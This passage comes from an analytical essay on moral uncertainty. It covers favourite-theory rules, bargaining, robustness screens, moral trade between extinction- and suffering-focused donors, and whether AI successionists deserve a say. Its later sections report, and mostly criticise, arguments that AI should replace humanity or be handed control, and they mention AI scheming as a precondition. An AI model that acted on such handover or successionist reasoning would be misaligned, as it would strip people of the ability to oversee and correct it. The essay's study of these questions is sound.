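MacAskill and colleagues give a simpler case, in which the variants of a view require the same act. Someone can kill one person to save ten. She has 40% credence in view A, which forbids the killing, and 60% in view B, a form of utilitarianism that requires it. Under My Favourite Theory, she should act on B, the view with more credence, and kill. Then she learns of a subtle distinction between two forms of utilitarianism and divides her credence in B equally between them. Both forms still require her to kill, but each now has only 30% of her credence, less than view A, so under the same rule she should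 not kill.

The effect becomes extreme with more variants. In Newberry and Ord's version, someone is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true but finds ten forms equally plausible. Each form gets 9%, so egoism, at 10%, becomes the favourite theory.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory in 2014, answered that two theories are versions of the same one only if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they differ. This test is definite, but it splits views very finely. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Tracy, who is almost certain of prioritarianism but unsure how much extra weight the worse off deserve. She has 1% credence in each of 98 versions and 2% in utilitarianism. All 98 versions recommend the more equal of two distributions, but utilitarianism is her favourite theory, so under My Favourite Theory she should choose the other distribution.

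Gustafsson has since rejected My Favourite Theory for other reasons but still thinks this objection fails. If the 98 versions obviously belong together, there must be some natural way of grouping theories, and the rule can use it. If they don't, the objection must rely on the idea that people should do what is most likely to be right, which can lead them through a cycle of choices that leaves them worse off. Gustafsson adds that needing an arbitrary number is a weakness in a moral theory, so perhaps such theories should lose. These replies show that the alternatives have problems too, but they don't make it sensible for Tracy to follow a theory she is 98% sure is false when all the others agree on what she should do.

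Other rules avoid the problem by adding up credences. Under expected choiceworthiness, B contributes 0.6 × V whether it is one view or two, because 0.3 × V + 0.3 × V = 0.6 × V. In a parliament where delegates vote as individuals, B has sixty votes either way. The version of Nash bargaining described earlier, which raises each view's gain to the power of its credence, also avoids the problem, because x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, call this property clone independence. The standard formula for bargaining between people has no credences and lacks this property.

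The table shows the share of a budget that goes to A's favourite project. It assumes that A and B each value only their own project, that the stakes are equal, and that each extra dollar does as much good as the last. In the two bargaining rows, neither project gets anything if there is no deal.

| Rule | B as one view | B as two variants |
|---|---|---|
| Most credible view | 0% | 100% |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 0% | 0% |
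| Budget shares by credence | 40% | 40% |
| Nash bargaining with credences | 40% | 40% |
| Nash bargaining without credences | 50% | 33% |
| Equal budget for each view | 50% | 33% |

When returns diminish, budget shares may no longer prevent the splitting of a moral view into variants from changing how money is spent. Suppose a view with $60 million would spend the first $30 million on one project and the rest on another, because the first project would by then have run out of good uses for money. If the view is split into two variants with $30 million each, and neither considers what the other is doing, both spend everything on the first project.

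Voting rules can also fail when variants of a view disagree about details. Suppose 40% of the delegates oppose any pause in AI development, 30% want a two-year pause and 30% want a three-year pause. If each delegate votes only for a first choice, the opponents win, although 60% want a pause. Ranked choice avoids this because when one pause option is eliminated, its supporters' votes can go to the other. Newberry and Ord's delegates would presumably agree on a length before the vote.

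Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found that Nash bargaining has a similar problem, because its answer can depend on how people divide up decisions. In their example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to local homeless people or to work to prevent extinction. She gives equal credence to total utilitarianism, which treats the donation as far more important, and common-sense morality, which treats the killing as far more important. If she bargains over each decision separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she bargains over both together, the two theories can trade, so she lets the two people die and gives the money to work to prevent extinction. The second answer is clearly better, but nobody can put all of life's choices into a single negotiation. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer expected choiceworthiness,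 which gives the same answer either way as long as the two issues are morally separate.

### Why longer menus block more

Adding an exact copy of a moral view doesn't change which interventions pass a robustness screen, because an intervention that is good on a view is also good on its duplicate. But the variants that philosophers distinguish usually differ somewhere, so splitting a view creates new vetoes. If a planner with 60% credence in view B realises that a project is bad on a version of B with 1% credence, that version alone can block the project.

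The number of views on the menu therefore matters a great deal. Suppose each view has an independent 10% chance of counting a given intervention as harmful, and otherwise counts it as good. The probability that all n views count it as good is 0.9ⁿ, which is 59% for five views, 35% for ten and 12% for twenty.

Real moral views aren't independent, because many share values and a single factual discovery, such as evidence that a safety test speeds up dangerous research, could turn most of them against an intervention. If twenty views fall into five families of four, and the views within each family always agree, the twenty block no more interventions than five views would.

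Interventions also differ in how controversial they are. Suppose four fifths of them are uncontroversial, and each view has a 2.5% chance of rejecting any one of these and a 40% chance of rejecting any of the others. Each view still rejects 10% of all interventions on average, but now 72% pass five views and 48% pass twenty.

Dependence between moral views can also make the screen stricter. If extinction is good on one view and bad on another, those two views are enough to block any project that mainly changes the risk of extinction. A large set of similar views may therefore block fewer projects than a small set of opposed ones.

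### Minimum credences

A minimum credence, like the 5% threshold described earlier, keeps the list of worldviews short. Rethink Priorities starts by asking users which worldviews they give "some non-trivial credence", but doesn't say how much that is. In the question session with Clatterbuck and colleagues, one participant wondered how seriously to take Nietzscheanism, since it isn't clear what makes a worldview plausible enough to count. Regardless of which views deserve a seat, any numerical cut-off has the weakness already mentioned, that splitting a view can drop it below the limit.

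A rule meant to exclude fringe views can exclude most of a person's credence. If Tracy ignores every theory in which she has less than 1.5% credence, she drops all 98 versions of prioritarianism, which together make up 98% of her credence, and is left with only utilitarianism.

Even a parliament with no official cut-off may have one in practice, because delegates come in whole numbers. In a parliament of 20, a view with 4% credence is entitled to 0.8 of a delegate, which rounds up to one. If the view is split into two variants with 2% each, each variant is entitled to 0.4 of a delegate, which rounds down to zero. Newberry and Ord note that a larger parliament would solve this. In a parliament of 1,000, the view would get 40 delegates whether or not it was split.

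Splitting a view also makes no difference under the earlier alternative, which applies the 5% limit to the total credence of all the views that object. Tracy's 98 versions of prioritarianism would count together whenever they agreed, because the rule groups views by their verdict on the project.

Adding up credences can produce cyclic preferences, which can lead a planner back to the option they started with. Newberry and Ord describe three equally credible theories that rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Gustafsson points out that requiring a larger majority makes such cycles rarer but doesn't rule them out. With a 5% limit on opposed credence, 21 equally credible views are enough to create a cycle. If their rankings of 21 policies rotate in the same way, a planner can keep moving to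 a policy that 20 of the views prefer, with only 4.8% of credence opposed each time, and return to the first policy after 21 moves.

The full screen can't produce a cycle like this, because if every move is an improvement on every view, so is the whole sequence. Still, real moral views are unlikely to line up in the way a cycle requires, and a planner who noticed the cycle could stop. The risk seems a small drawback to accept for a rule that gives the same answer however finely someone divides the views.

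## Moral trade over extinction and suffering

Real people with different moral views can make deals, just as the imaginary delegates in a moral parliament do. Two groups working on AI risk have good reason to try. One wants a large, flourishing future, and the other wants above all to prevent extreme suffering. Both support research on AI safety, but they disagree about whether preventing human extinction does any good.

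### Why AI differs from other extinction risks

Lukas Gloor explained the disagreement in a 2018 essay, *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*. For Gloor, whether a view is downside-focused depends on facts as well as values, so even a total utilitarian would qualify if the future looked bad enough. As a rough guide, Gloor includes views on which preventing extreme suffering is 100 to 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness.

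Suppose there is a 10% chance that life on Earth continues much as it is today, and another 10% chance that a civilisation spreads through space and creates suffering on an astronomical scale. Turning the first future into a paradise would prevent far less suffering than reducing the chance of the second from 10% to 9%. People with downside-focused views therefore have more reason to try to prevent the worst futures than to try to bring about the best ones.

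Extinction would rule out the worst futures humanity could cause, since a species that dies out on Earth can't take suffering to other planets. But Gloor thought a pandemic or nuclear war had an 80–90% chance of merely delaying the settlement of space, because survivors would rebuild. Preventing such a catastrophe would then raise the chance of settlement by only 10 to 20 percentage points. It would also avoid a second attempt at civilisation, which might be more violent than the first. Gloor tentatively judged that the harm from making settlement more likely outweighed this benefit. Helping survivors rebuild looked somewhat worse to Gloor, because it would make settlement more likely without avoiding the collapse.

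AI differs from other extinction risks because a superintelligent system that killed everyone would probably go on to settle space itself. It might create huge numbers of minds as workers or in simulations, and it would have no reason to care if they suffered. A system with compassionate goals would avoid most of this suffering, so alignment research can be valuable even to someone who doesn't care whether humanity survives.

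Gloor's main worry about alignment research is the near miss. If developers tried to build an AI that creates as many happy minds as possible but got the definition of happiness slightly wrong, it might create vast numbers of miserable ones. A rival AI could also extort resources from an AI that cares about suffering by threatening to cause it. Gloor therefore rated alignment research as neutral or slightly positive if researchers ignore these dangers, and strongly positive if they guard against them. Precautions include building systems that people can still correct and not giving early systems a complete specification of human values.

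For people torn between the two outlooks, Gloor proposed a joint portfolio. It would include careful AI safety research, policies to prevent an AI arms race, international cooperation and greater concern for non-human minds. It could also include work that is bad on one outlook if the benefit on the other is much larger. Work to prevent extinction might qualify, with extra work to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering to offset the harm. In return, people with downside-focused views should never try to make extinction more likely.

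Some people think this compromise is unnecessary because they would keep humanity alive and let wiser descendants decide whether settling space is worth the risk. Gloor replied that if wise and compassionate people control the future, they will already have avoided most of the worst outcomes. The danger is that such people lose control, and keeping humanity alive does little to prevent that. Gloor still gave the argument some weight, because our descendants will know more than we do.

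### How moral trade works

Gloor's portfolio could be one person's answer to moral uncertainty, but two people who are each sure of their own view can reach a similar result by trading. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the example of two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to the same cause as Paul. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they value more, and neither has to change the other's mind.

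Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. It can work even when people want opposite things. For example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the combined $2,000 to Oxfam instead.

They don't need to agree on which campaign is more effective. Suppose each thinks their own side uses money twice as well as the other. Each would then see the two donations together as worth the same as an unopposed $500 for their own side. Both should prefer that the combined $2,000 go to Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

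A trade has to be better for both parties than what would happen without it, and they need to trust each other about two things. The first is that the other person is keeping the bargain. Victoria can't watch all of Paul's meals, but the two of them can check in once a year. Strangers could exchange donation receipts or put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat.

It is harder to know what the other person would have done anyway. If Paul was already about to give up meat, Victoria's payment changes nothing. Paul himself may not know what he would have done. Ord doesn't think contract law can solve this. The problem is smallest in short deals between friends or people with a reputation for honesty.

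Organised moral trade has a short history. In the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites helped voters in different states swap votes, and a federal appeals court later ruled in favour of the practice. In 2012, the site Repledge planned to pair donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. It closed before making any trades, presumably because of unresolved questions about election law.

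### A trade between two donors

Suppose Anna and Ben each have $1 million to give. Anna wants a large, flourishing future, and Ben wants to prevent extreme suffering. The table shows how much good $1 million would do according to each donor.

| Project | Anna's view | Ben's view |
|---|---|---|
| Refuges to help humanity rebuild after a catastrophe (Anna's first choice) | +10 | −6 |
| Early warning of pandemics (Anna's second choice) | +8 | −1 |
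| Campaign against settling space (Ben's first choice) | −6 | +10 |
| Limits on AI training that might cause suffering (Ben's second choice) | −1 | +8 |
| Safety tests for new AI models | +3 | +3 |

The figures for the second choices assume that the other donor runs the project. Anna knows people at AI companies who could put the training limits into practice, and Ben works with health ministries that could set up the warning system. If they ran their own second choices, each project would have half the effect.

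Without a deal, both fund their first choices, and the result is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to each. If Anna pays for the training limits and Ben pays for the warning system, the result is worth 8 − 1 = 7 to each. If each gave up their first choice and funded their own second choice instead, the result would be worth only 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 to each.

Under a robustness screen, Anna and Ben could fund only the safety tests, which would give each of them 6. That is better than no deal but worse than the trade, because the trade includes two projects that the screen rejects, and each donor accepts a small loss in return for a larger gain. A single planner could put together the same portfolio, but in the trade neither donor needs any credence in the other's view.

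The screen and the trade also use different baselines. An intervention passes the screen if it is better than doing nothing, whereas a trade only has to be better than what the parties would otherwise do. If Anna's and Ben's first choices did enough damage to each other's goals, both might accept a deal that left them worse off than if neither had spent anything.

This gives Ben a reason to lie. Suppose he has already decided against the campaign and would fund safety tests if there were no deal. Anna would then get 10 + 3 = 13, and Ben would get −6 + 3 = −3. The trade would leave Anna 6 worse off and Ben 10 better off. Anna would refuse it if she knew his real plan, so Ben benefits from pretending that he still plans to fund the campaign.

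### The 2019 guidelines

In 2019, two groups made a similar exchange over how to write about the future. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which worked on preventing astronomical suffering, reported that it had developed communication guidelines with Nick Beckstead, then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Each side wrote guidelines for its own community.

*EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) asked suffering-focused writers to discuss practical ways to prevent astronomical suffering instead of how bad the future could be overall. It asked writers who did discuss the larger question to include some of the best arguments against their own position. Vollmer and colleagues worried that someone who expected a terrible future and ignored other people's values might try to cause extinction. They also expected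 benefits for their own cause, including joint retreats with leading alignment researchers and better access to large donors.

Beckstead (2019) responded with *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, asking writers on the other side to acknowledge that humanity could survive and still have a tragic future. He also asked them to say when an argument assumes that future lives will be good on average and, where appropriate, to mention ways to prevent astronomical harm. The endorsers included Open Philanthropy, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord. Both documents put truth ahead of cooperation if the two conflicted.

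It is less clear whether money was part of the deal. At about the same time, Open Philanthropy recommended granting EAF $1 million over two years, and Beckstead was one of the two grant investigators. Open Philanthropy said it had felt ambivalent about EAF's work and wanted to encourage "greater emphasis on shared objectives between different value systems". EAF cited the grant as an example of the funder interest it expected the guidelines to produce.

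Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who had worked for EAF's research arm, published a critical account of these events. Knutsson (2019) gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without EAF's guidelines. He asked both organisations whether the grant was conditional on the guidelines. Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to its published explanation, and EAF declined to answer. It therefore remains unclear whether the grant was conditional, although the exchange of guidelines is well documented.

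One commenter on EAF's report thought the exchange was lopsided. People who want a flourishing future already have reason to worry about astronomical suffering, so they give up little by mentioning it, whereas EAF was asking its own side to weaken the case for its values. EAF replied that the two sets of guidelines made fairly similar requests and that balanced writing would be more persuasive anyway. EAF's side does seem to have made the larger concession in what it wrote. But a trade can benefit both sides without being equal, and EAF cared more about getting research done than about persuading people of its moral views.

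It is also uncertain how much EAF's promise changed what suffering-focused writers did. Vollmer and colleagues said that many of their recommendations would be worth following even if nobody cooperated in return. If suffering-focused writers would have followed them anyway, Beckstead's side got less from the exchange than it seemed to.

The deal also affected people who had not agreed to it. A journal had accepted Knutsson's paper about whether certain moral views imply that destroying the world could be right. Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract. Knutsson refused, and soon left EAF's research arm. Vollmer and colleagues had said they did not presume to speak for the whole suffering-focused community, but they had kept the guidelines private while encouraging others to follow them. EAF published the guidelines in December 2019 and admitted it should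 have done so sooner and sought feedback more systematically.

Ord warned that a moral trade is sure to be an improvement only for the people who make it, although he expected most trades to benefit outsiders too. In this case, the trade may have hurt a writer who wanted to defend pessimism about the future, even if it helped research on preventing suffering.

### Power and threats

In the long run, such groups may have to bargain over who controls advanced AI. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes a hypothetical race between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in it. The winner gets an outcome it values at 100, and the loser gets nothing. If each side has a 50% chance of winning, racing has an expected value of 50 for each. Instead, they could agree to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting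 with the ones the ecologists care about least. Each side might then get 60 for certain.

Tomasik applies the same reasoning to settling space. He has serious reservations about it, but he is willing to let others do it because they care about it a lot, and he hopes they will keep safeguards against suffering in return. Gloor recommends a similar bargain.

Each side's share depends on its power. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning the race, they can expect 80% of what they want without a deal, and the other side can expect 20%. In Tomasik's example, the Nash solution raises these to about 88% and 34%. Both sides gain, but the weaker one still gets only about a third of what it wants. Tomasik dislikes this but sees no way to avoid it.

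A robustness screen has the opposite weakness, because any view it considers can block a project, even if nobody holds that view. In a trade, a view has influence only if someone who holds it has something to offer. Animals and future people can't bargain, so they depend on others to do it for them. Their advocates might not need much power. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that if improving the lives of digital beings takes few resources, a minority that cares about them could pay everyone else to do it.

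The gains from trade are largest when one side is easy to satisfy. In one of Forethought's examples, people with common-sense values get the Milky Way, total utilitarians get all the other galaxies, and both end up with nearly everything they want. Two groups that both want as many resources as possible have less to offer each other, unless some use of those resources is good on both views. For example, people who value only pleasure and people who value only wisdom could create beings with plenty of both.

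Some people might even prefer fighting to compromise. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks a brain's value grows with the square of its size. Splitting the available matter evenly would give this person a quarter of the possible value, while fighting with an even chance of winning all of it would give half in expectation. Tomasik thinks such values are rare.

Threats are a more serious problem. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Ord describes a milder version, in which someone starts eating meat so that vegetarians will pay him to stop. Ord expects people to stop making such offers if the offers do more harm than good. But Bob can't end Alice's threat by declining to trade,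 because she can carry it out anyway.

People with downside-focused views have the most to fear from such threats. If Alice carries out hers, the suffering may outweigh the good from many ordinary trades. Forethought argues that, on views that give suffering extra weight, the future could lose most of its value even if people devote only a small share of its resources to carrying out threats. Will MacAskill still thinks that partial moral agreement combined with trade is the most likely route to a near-best future, but he counts threats among the three main obstacles.

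### Moral public goods

Trade can also involve many people who each value the same thing a little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Like other public goods, it benefits everyone, whether or not they help pay for it.

In Forethought's example, a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with flourishing civilisations that everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations, and doesn't care about anyone else's simulations. Without an agreement, they all choose simulations. If they all agree to create flourishing civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies that they value a thousandth as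 much, which is 1,000 times better for them than one galaxy of simulations. By comparison, if two people with separate goals and a galaxy each found a perfect way to serve both goals at once, each would only double what they had.

Preventing astronomical suffering could be a moral public good, because people who care mainly about other things would still pay something to avoid it. Suppose 1,000 donors each think a dollar spent on preventing it does as much good as two cents spent on their favourite cause. None of them would give a dollar alone. But if all 1,000 gave a dollar, each would value the result as much as $20 spent on their own cause. The deal is worthwhile for any group of more than 50 such donors.

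The same work would pass a robustness screen based on these donors' views, but that wouldn't get it funded. Each donor would do better still by keeping their dollar while the other 999 paid. Governments overcome this by taxing everyone, which may include people who don't value the result. Forethought had hoped that superintelligent AI would make voluntary contracts work, but found the problem surprisingly hard. People might even change their values so that they no longer cared about the shared good and had no reason to pay for it.

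A group may also choose a narrower goal than the one most people share. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values a benefit to the nation 100 times as much as a benefit to everyone. For the nationalist, joining a billion fellow nationalists is therefore ten times as attractive as joining all ten billion people. Some people give a fixed share of their income to moral causes regardless of how much good it does, so a better deal wouldn't persuade them to give more.

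Cooperation may also make threats easier, because a group with shared values can be threatened with something that all its members hate. Forethought doesn't expect this to cancel out the gains for most people. But people with downside-focused views would bear the risk of those threats and benefit less from cooperation, so they have reason to ask for protection against threats before joining a larger bargain.

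## Whether AI successionists and AI-welfare advocates get a say

People get a say in a moral trade by having something to offer, but they get one in a robustness screen only if the planner includes their view. Successionists believe that AI systems could rightly replace humanity. Giving them a veto could block much of the work meant to keep people alive and in charge, but the planner's reason for leaving them out may also exclude less alarming views, such as the concern that AI systems could suffer.

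### The Worthy Successor symposium

In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher who hosts a podcast about what should come after humanity, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. Its subject was the "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace us. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended after agreeing to quote only the keynote speakers by name, and described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

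Faggella began his argument with consciousness, which he compared to a flame. He said it may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is the torch that currently carries it. He asked why we shouldn't let an AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and experience kinds of bliss that people can't imagine.

Over drinks afterwards, a biologist proposed merging people with AI and then letting the AI direct its own evolution, and accepted that only some humans would survive. A researcher from a major AI company was content for no humans to survive. The researcher said the human spirit would live on in AI systems because they had learned from human writing. Other guests wanted to transform humanity rather than end it. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him that most people in the room disagreed.

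Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with people from think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. Samuel concluded that successionism is becoming highly influential. The guest list is weak evidence of that, because people can go to hear an argument without accepting it, as Carson did.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to the label because many people who reject AI successionism also want posthumans to replace our species, provided that the posthumans are transformed versions of existing people. A planner who excludes successionism because it welcomes the end of the species would have to decide whether to exclude this view too.

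### Replacement, permission and AI welfare

The claim that AI should replace humanity implies that keeping humans in charge would be a moral mistake. It is much stronger than the claim that a worthy successor would be acceptable, which allows people to hand over the future but doesn't require it. Neither claim follows from the view that AI systems may have interests that matter morally, just as someone can care about the suffering of farm animals without wanting animals to replace humanity.

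These claims have different consequences for work on AI risk.

| Claim | Alignment research | A long delay | Permanent human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should replace humanity | − if an unaligned AI would probably be a good successor | − | − |
| A worthy successor would be acceptable | + | + if people use the time to learn what would make a successor worthy | Depends on how much better the successor would be |
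| AI systems may have interests that count | Depends on the methods | + if it prevents mistreatment | − unless people treat the systems well |

According to Samuel, successionists think it is wrong even to align AI systems with human values. But their goal gives them a reason to support some alignment research. Suppose a future under human control is worth 1, a future under a worthy successor is worth 10, and a future under an AI with no conscious experience is worth 0. If an unaligned AI has a probability q of being worthy, the expected value of its takeover is 10q. Research that keeps humans in control is therefore better when q is below 10%.

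The threshold rises if humans might create a worthy successor later. If the chance of that is 20%, the future under human control is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, so the research is better whenever q is below 28%. A successionist who opposes the research must therefore believe that an unaligned AI has a fairly good chance of being worthy.

Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, complains that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might be desirable, and then treat it as support for the much bolder claim that the forms we are likely to get would be good. The modest claim concerns the 10 in the example, and the bolder one concerns q.

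A worthy successor need not replace humans. In Faggella's podcast interview *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, Joe Carlsmith, then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, describes the successor as a wiser civilisation in which AI tools help people think more clearly and understand what is good. Most of the views discussed so far could support that, although a negative utilitarian would want to know how much suffering it would contain.

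### Handing over decisions while humans survive

Successionists accept human extinction. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, distinguishes them from "handoverists", who want humans to survive but would let AI decide where civilisation goes.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues for such a handover. The essay argues that AI systems could become more virtuous than people, because developers can build them with moral aims, whereas evolution shaped people without any such aims. They could also be more intelligent, and fast enough to deal with dangers that arise too quickly for human institutions. Bentham's Bulldog wants them to keep examining moral arguments and changing their priorities, because AI systems that only enforced today's values might make today's moral errors permanent.

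Before handing over control to AI systems, people would need strong evidence that the systems weren't scheming. The systems would also need to be good at philosophy, stable in their preferences, willing to revise their values and far more intelligent than humans, and they would have to prove themselves on smaller decisions, such as those involved in running a company. On this view, alignment research is clearly good and permanent human control is bad. Bentham's Bulldog is wary of short-term efforts to prevent a handover because they make it less likely ever to happen.

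The argument depends on very rough guesses about value. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that a world that compromises between reasonable moral theories would be worth less than 10% of one that follows the correct theory, and that a world that follows no moral plan, the expected result if humans stay in charge, would be worth less than 10% of the compromise. Human control would then achieve less than 1% of the possible value, so even a handover with a 1% chance of the best world and a 99% chance of a worthless one would be better. The conditions for a handover are much stricter than that, which is wise, since the guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

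Bentham's Bulldog compares the handover to representative democracy, in which voters already give power to other people. The comparison leaves out that voters can remove their representatives. The condition about revising values requires the AI systems to be willing to change their minds, but it doesn't give humans a way to take power back.

Another reply to the worry about disenfranchisement is that humans could keep control of nearby space while AI systems use distant space to create as much value as possible. This resembles the division of galaxies that Forethought suggested. Many people would be satisfied with this deal if they could rely on it, but they would have no way to enforce it after giving up power.

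The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* raises a different doubt about human control through imaginary memoirs of humans who serve ants. In one, humans do only what ants can understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters, and a fungus wipes out many colonies because nobody has studied disease. In another, humans enjoy killing anteaters, so they breed huge numbers and release them beside the colonies. When the humans may study disease but take only actions that ants would recognise, they can lead infected ants away from the nest but can't develop an antifungal drug.

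Conitzer argues that our concepts may be too limited for us to give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions, even if it obeys them perfectly. That could make human control less valuable than it sounds. But Conitzer doesn't argue for or against giving AI its freedom, and the ants would hardly be better off if humans ignored them. The memoirs could equally be a reason not to build such an AI.

By November 2026, leaders of AI companies were publicly debating whether people should willingly step aside for AI (Mills 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Sam Altman of OpenAI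 and Alexandr Wang of Meta had also warned against a handover or a loss of human agency, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026).

These statements may settle less than they seem to. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that the companies have no workable alternative to a handover, and that every plan for avoiding one is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. If that is right, nobody can consistently support both human control and the rapid development of superintelligence.

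### The case for a vote

A set of moral views that includes total utilitarianism already includes much of what successionists believe. If AI systems could turn resources into far more wellbeing than humans can, a total utilitarian should want them to have most of the resources, and might accept human extinction to achieve this. Excluding "successionism" from the set would therefore change little. The remaining disagreement may be mostly factual, for example about whether AI systems can be conscious and whether anyone could check.

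Successionism also has powerful adherents. Samuel recounts that in 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement in 2022, has written that it has no particular allegiance to biological life. People with influence over AI companies can obstruct a safety project, so its supporters have good reason to negotiate with them. But the influence of successionists is little evidence that they are right.

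Excluding views because they are unwelcome is also dangerous. Many people find the wish to protect AI systems from mistreatment absurd, but a planner who dropped every view that sounded absurd would never discover a moral mistake that everyone around them shared. This seems a good reason to listen to successionists. It is less clear whether it justifies giving them a veto, since a planner can learn from an argument without letting its proponents block a project.

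### The case against

Most people don't want what successionists want. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research survey that asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about futures that AI companies would count as successes, in which humans survive. Even so, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% had a negative view of a future run by AI, and 72% opposed legal rights for AI. In another poll, described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), eight in ten wanted AI to stay under human control. Support for human extinction is presumably much lower than support for a handover to AI.

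Kulveit adds that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. Replacement would also be irreversible, and we don't understand consciousness or value well enough to know what would disappear along with humanity. Kulveit thinks people could become much wiser, individually and collectively, and that a handover by those wiser people would be very different from one driven by competition between companies.

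These are excellent reasons not to carry out a succession, but weaker reasons not to consult successionists, who could use a robustness screen to block other people's projects but not to advance their own. Blocking can still do harm, as with the pro-extinctionist veto discussed earlier. If companies are on course to build AI that nobody can control, blocking alignment research may bring about the replacement of humanity that most people reject.

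Kulveit mainly tries to explain why successionism might spread. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could kill everyone, yet they want to think of themselves as good. They may also be sad that AI will make human achievements obsolete, or afraid of ending up on the wrong side of history. The belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves this discomfort because it lets the builders see themselves as heroes. Kulveit expects such beliefs to spread whether or not they are true.

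One reader objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. Kulveit replied that some similar concerns apply to people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and accepted that using several examples would have been better. The objection is fair, because most of Kulveit's essay is about the psychology of successionism, and the arguments against it appear only briefly, in an appendix.

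Kulveit's account weakens the argument from real adherents. If people at AI companies would find successionism attractive whether or not it were true, the number who accept it is weak evidence of its merits. But a motive for believing successionism doesn't make it false, and people who would rather not die also have a motive for rejecting it. The account also doesn't affect the argument from total utilitarianism, which doesn't depend on how many people accept successionism.

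Some opponents of succession don't rely on a general theory. They don't want AI to replace humanity, just as they wouldn't want smarter and kinder strangers to replace their families. They don't have to claim that humans matter more from a neutral point of view, and they may welcome gradual changes that each generation endorses. If sincere belief is enough to give successionists a say, it should give these people one too.

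### Rules for admitting a view

A planner could admit only views above some minimum credence, such as the earlier 5% threshold. Whether successionism passes may depend more on the planner's factual beliefs than on moral ones. Suppose a planner has 30% credence in total utilitarianism and sees a 20% chance that AI systems would use resources far better than humans would. The planner then has 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% credence in a successionist conclusion and must admit it. If the planner lowers the 20% to 10%, credence in the conclusion falls to 3% and the planner excludes it. The planner would also exclude the concern that current AI systems can suffer if they gave it 3% credence.

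Counting adherents avoids relying on one person's credences, but someone still has to choose whom to count. Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, a figure that Williams (2026) repeats in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, so the estimate is rough. Even if the true figure is half that, handover would easily qualify in a poll of AI safety researchers, but it might do badly in a poll of the public. Requiring wide public support would probably also exclude negative utilitarianism, and perhaps total utilitarianism.

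Kulveit points out that AI systems can hold and spread successionist ideas themselves. If their opinions counted, a company could create millions of adherents by training one model and copying it, which could make such a count meaningless.

Another rule would admit the views that people would still hold after careful reflection. Bentham's Bulldog suggests something like this if there are no moral facts. For example, after ideal reflection, 50% of humans might be total utilitarians, 30% might hold a person-affecting view and 20% might hold a critical-level view (on which adding a happy life is good only if its wellbeing exceeds some minimum). AI systems would then act on the decisions of a parliament with those proportions.

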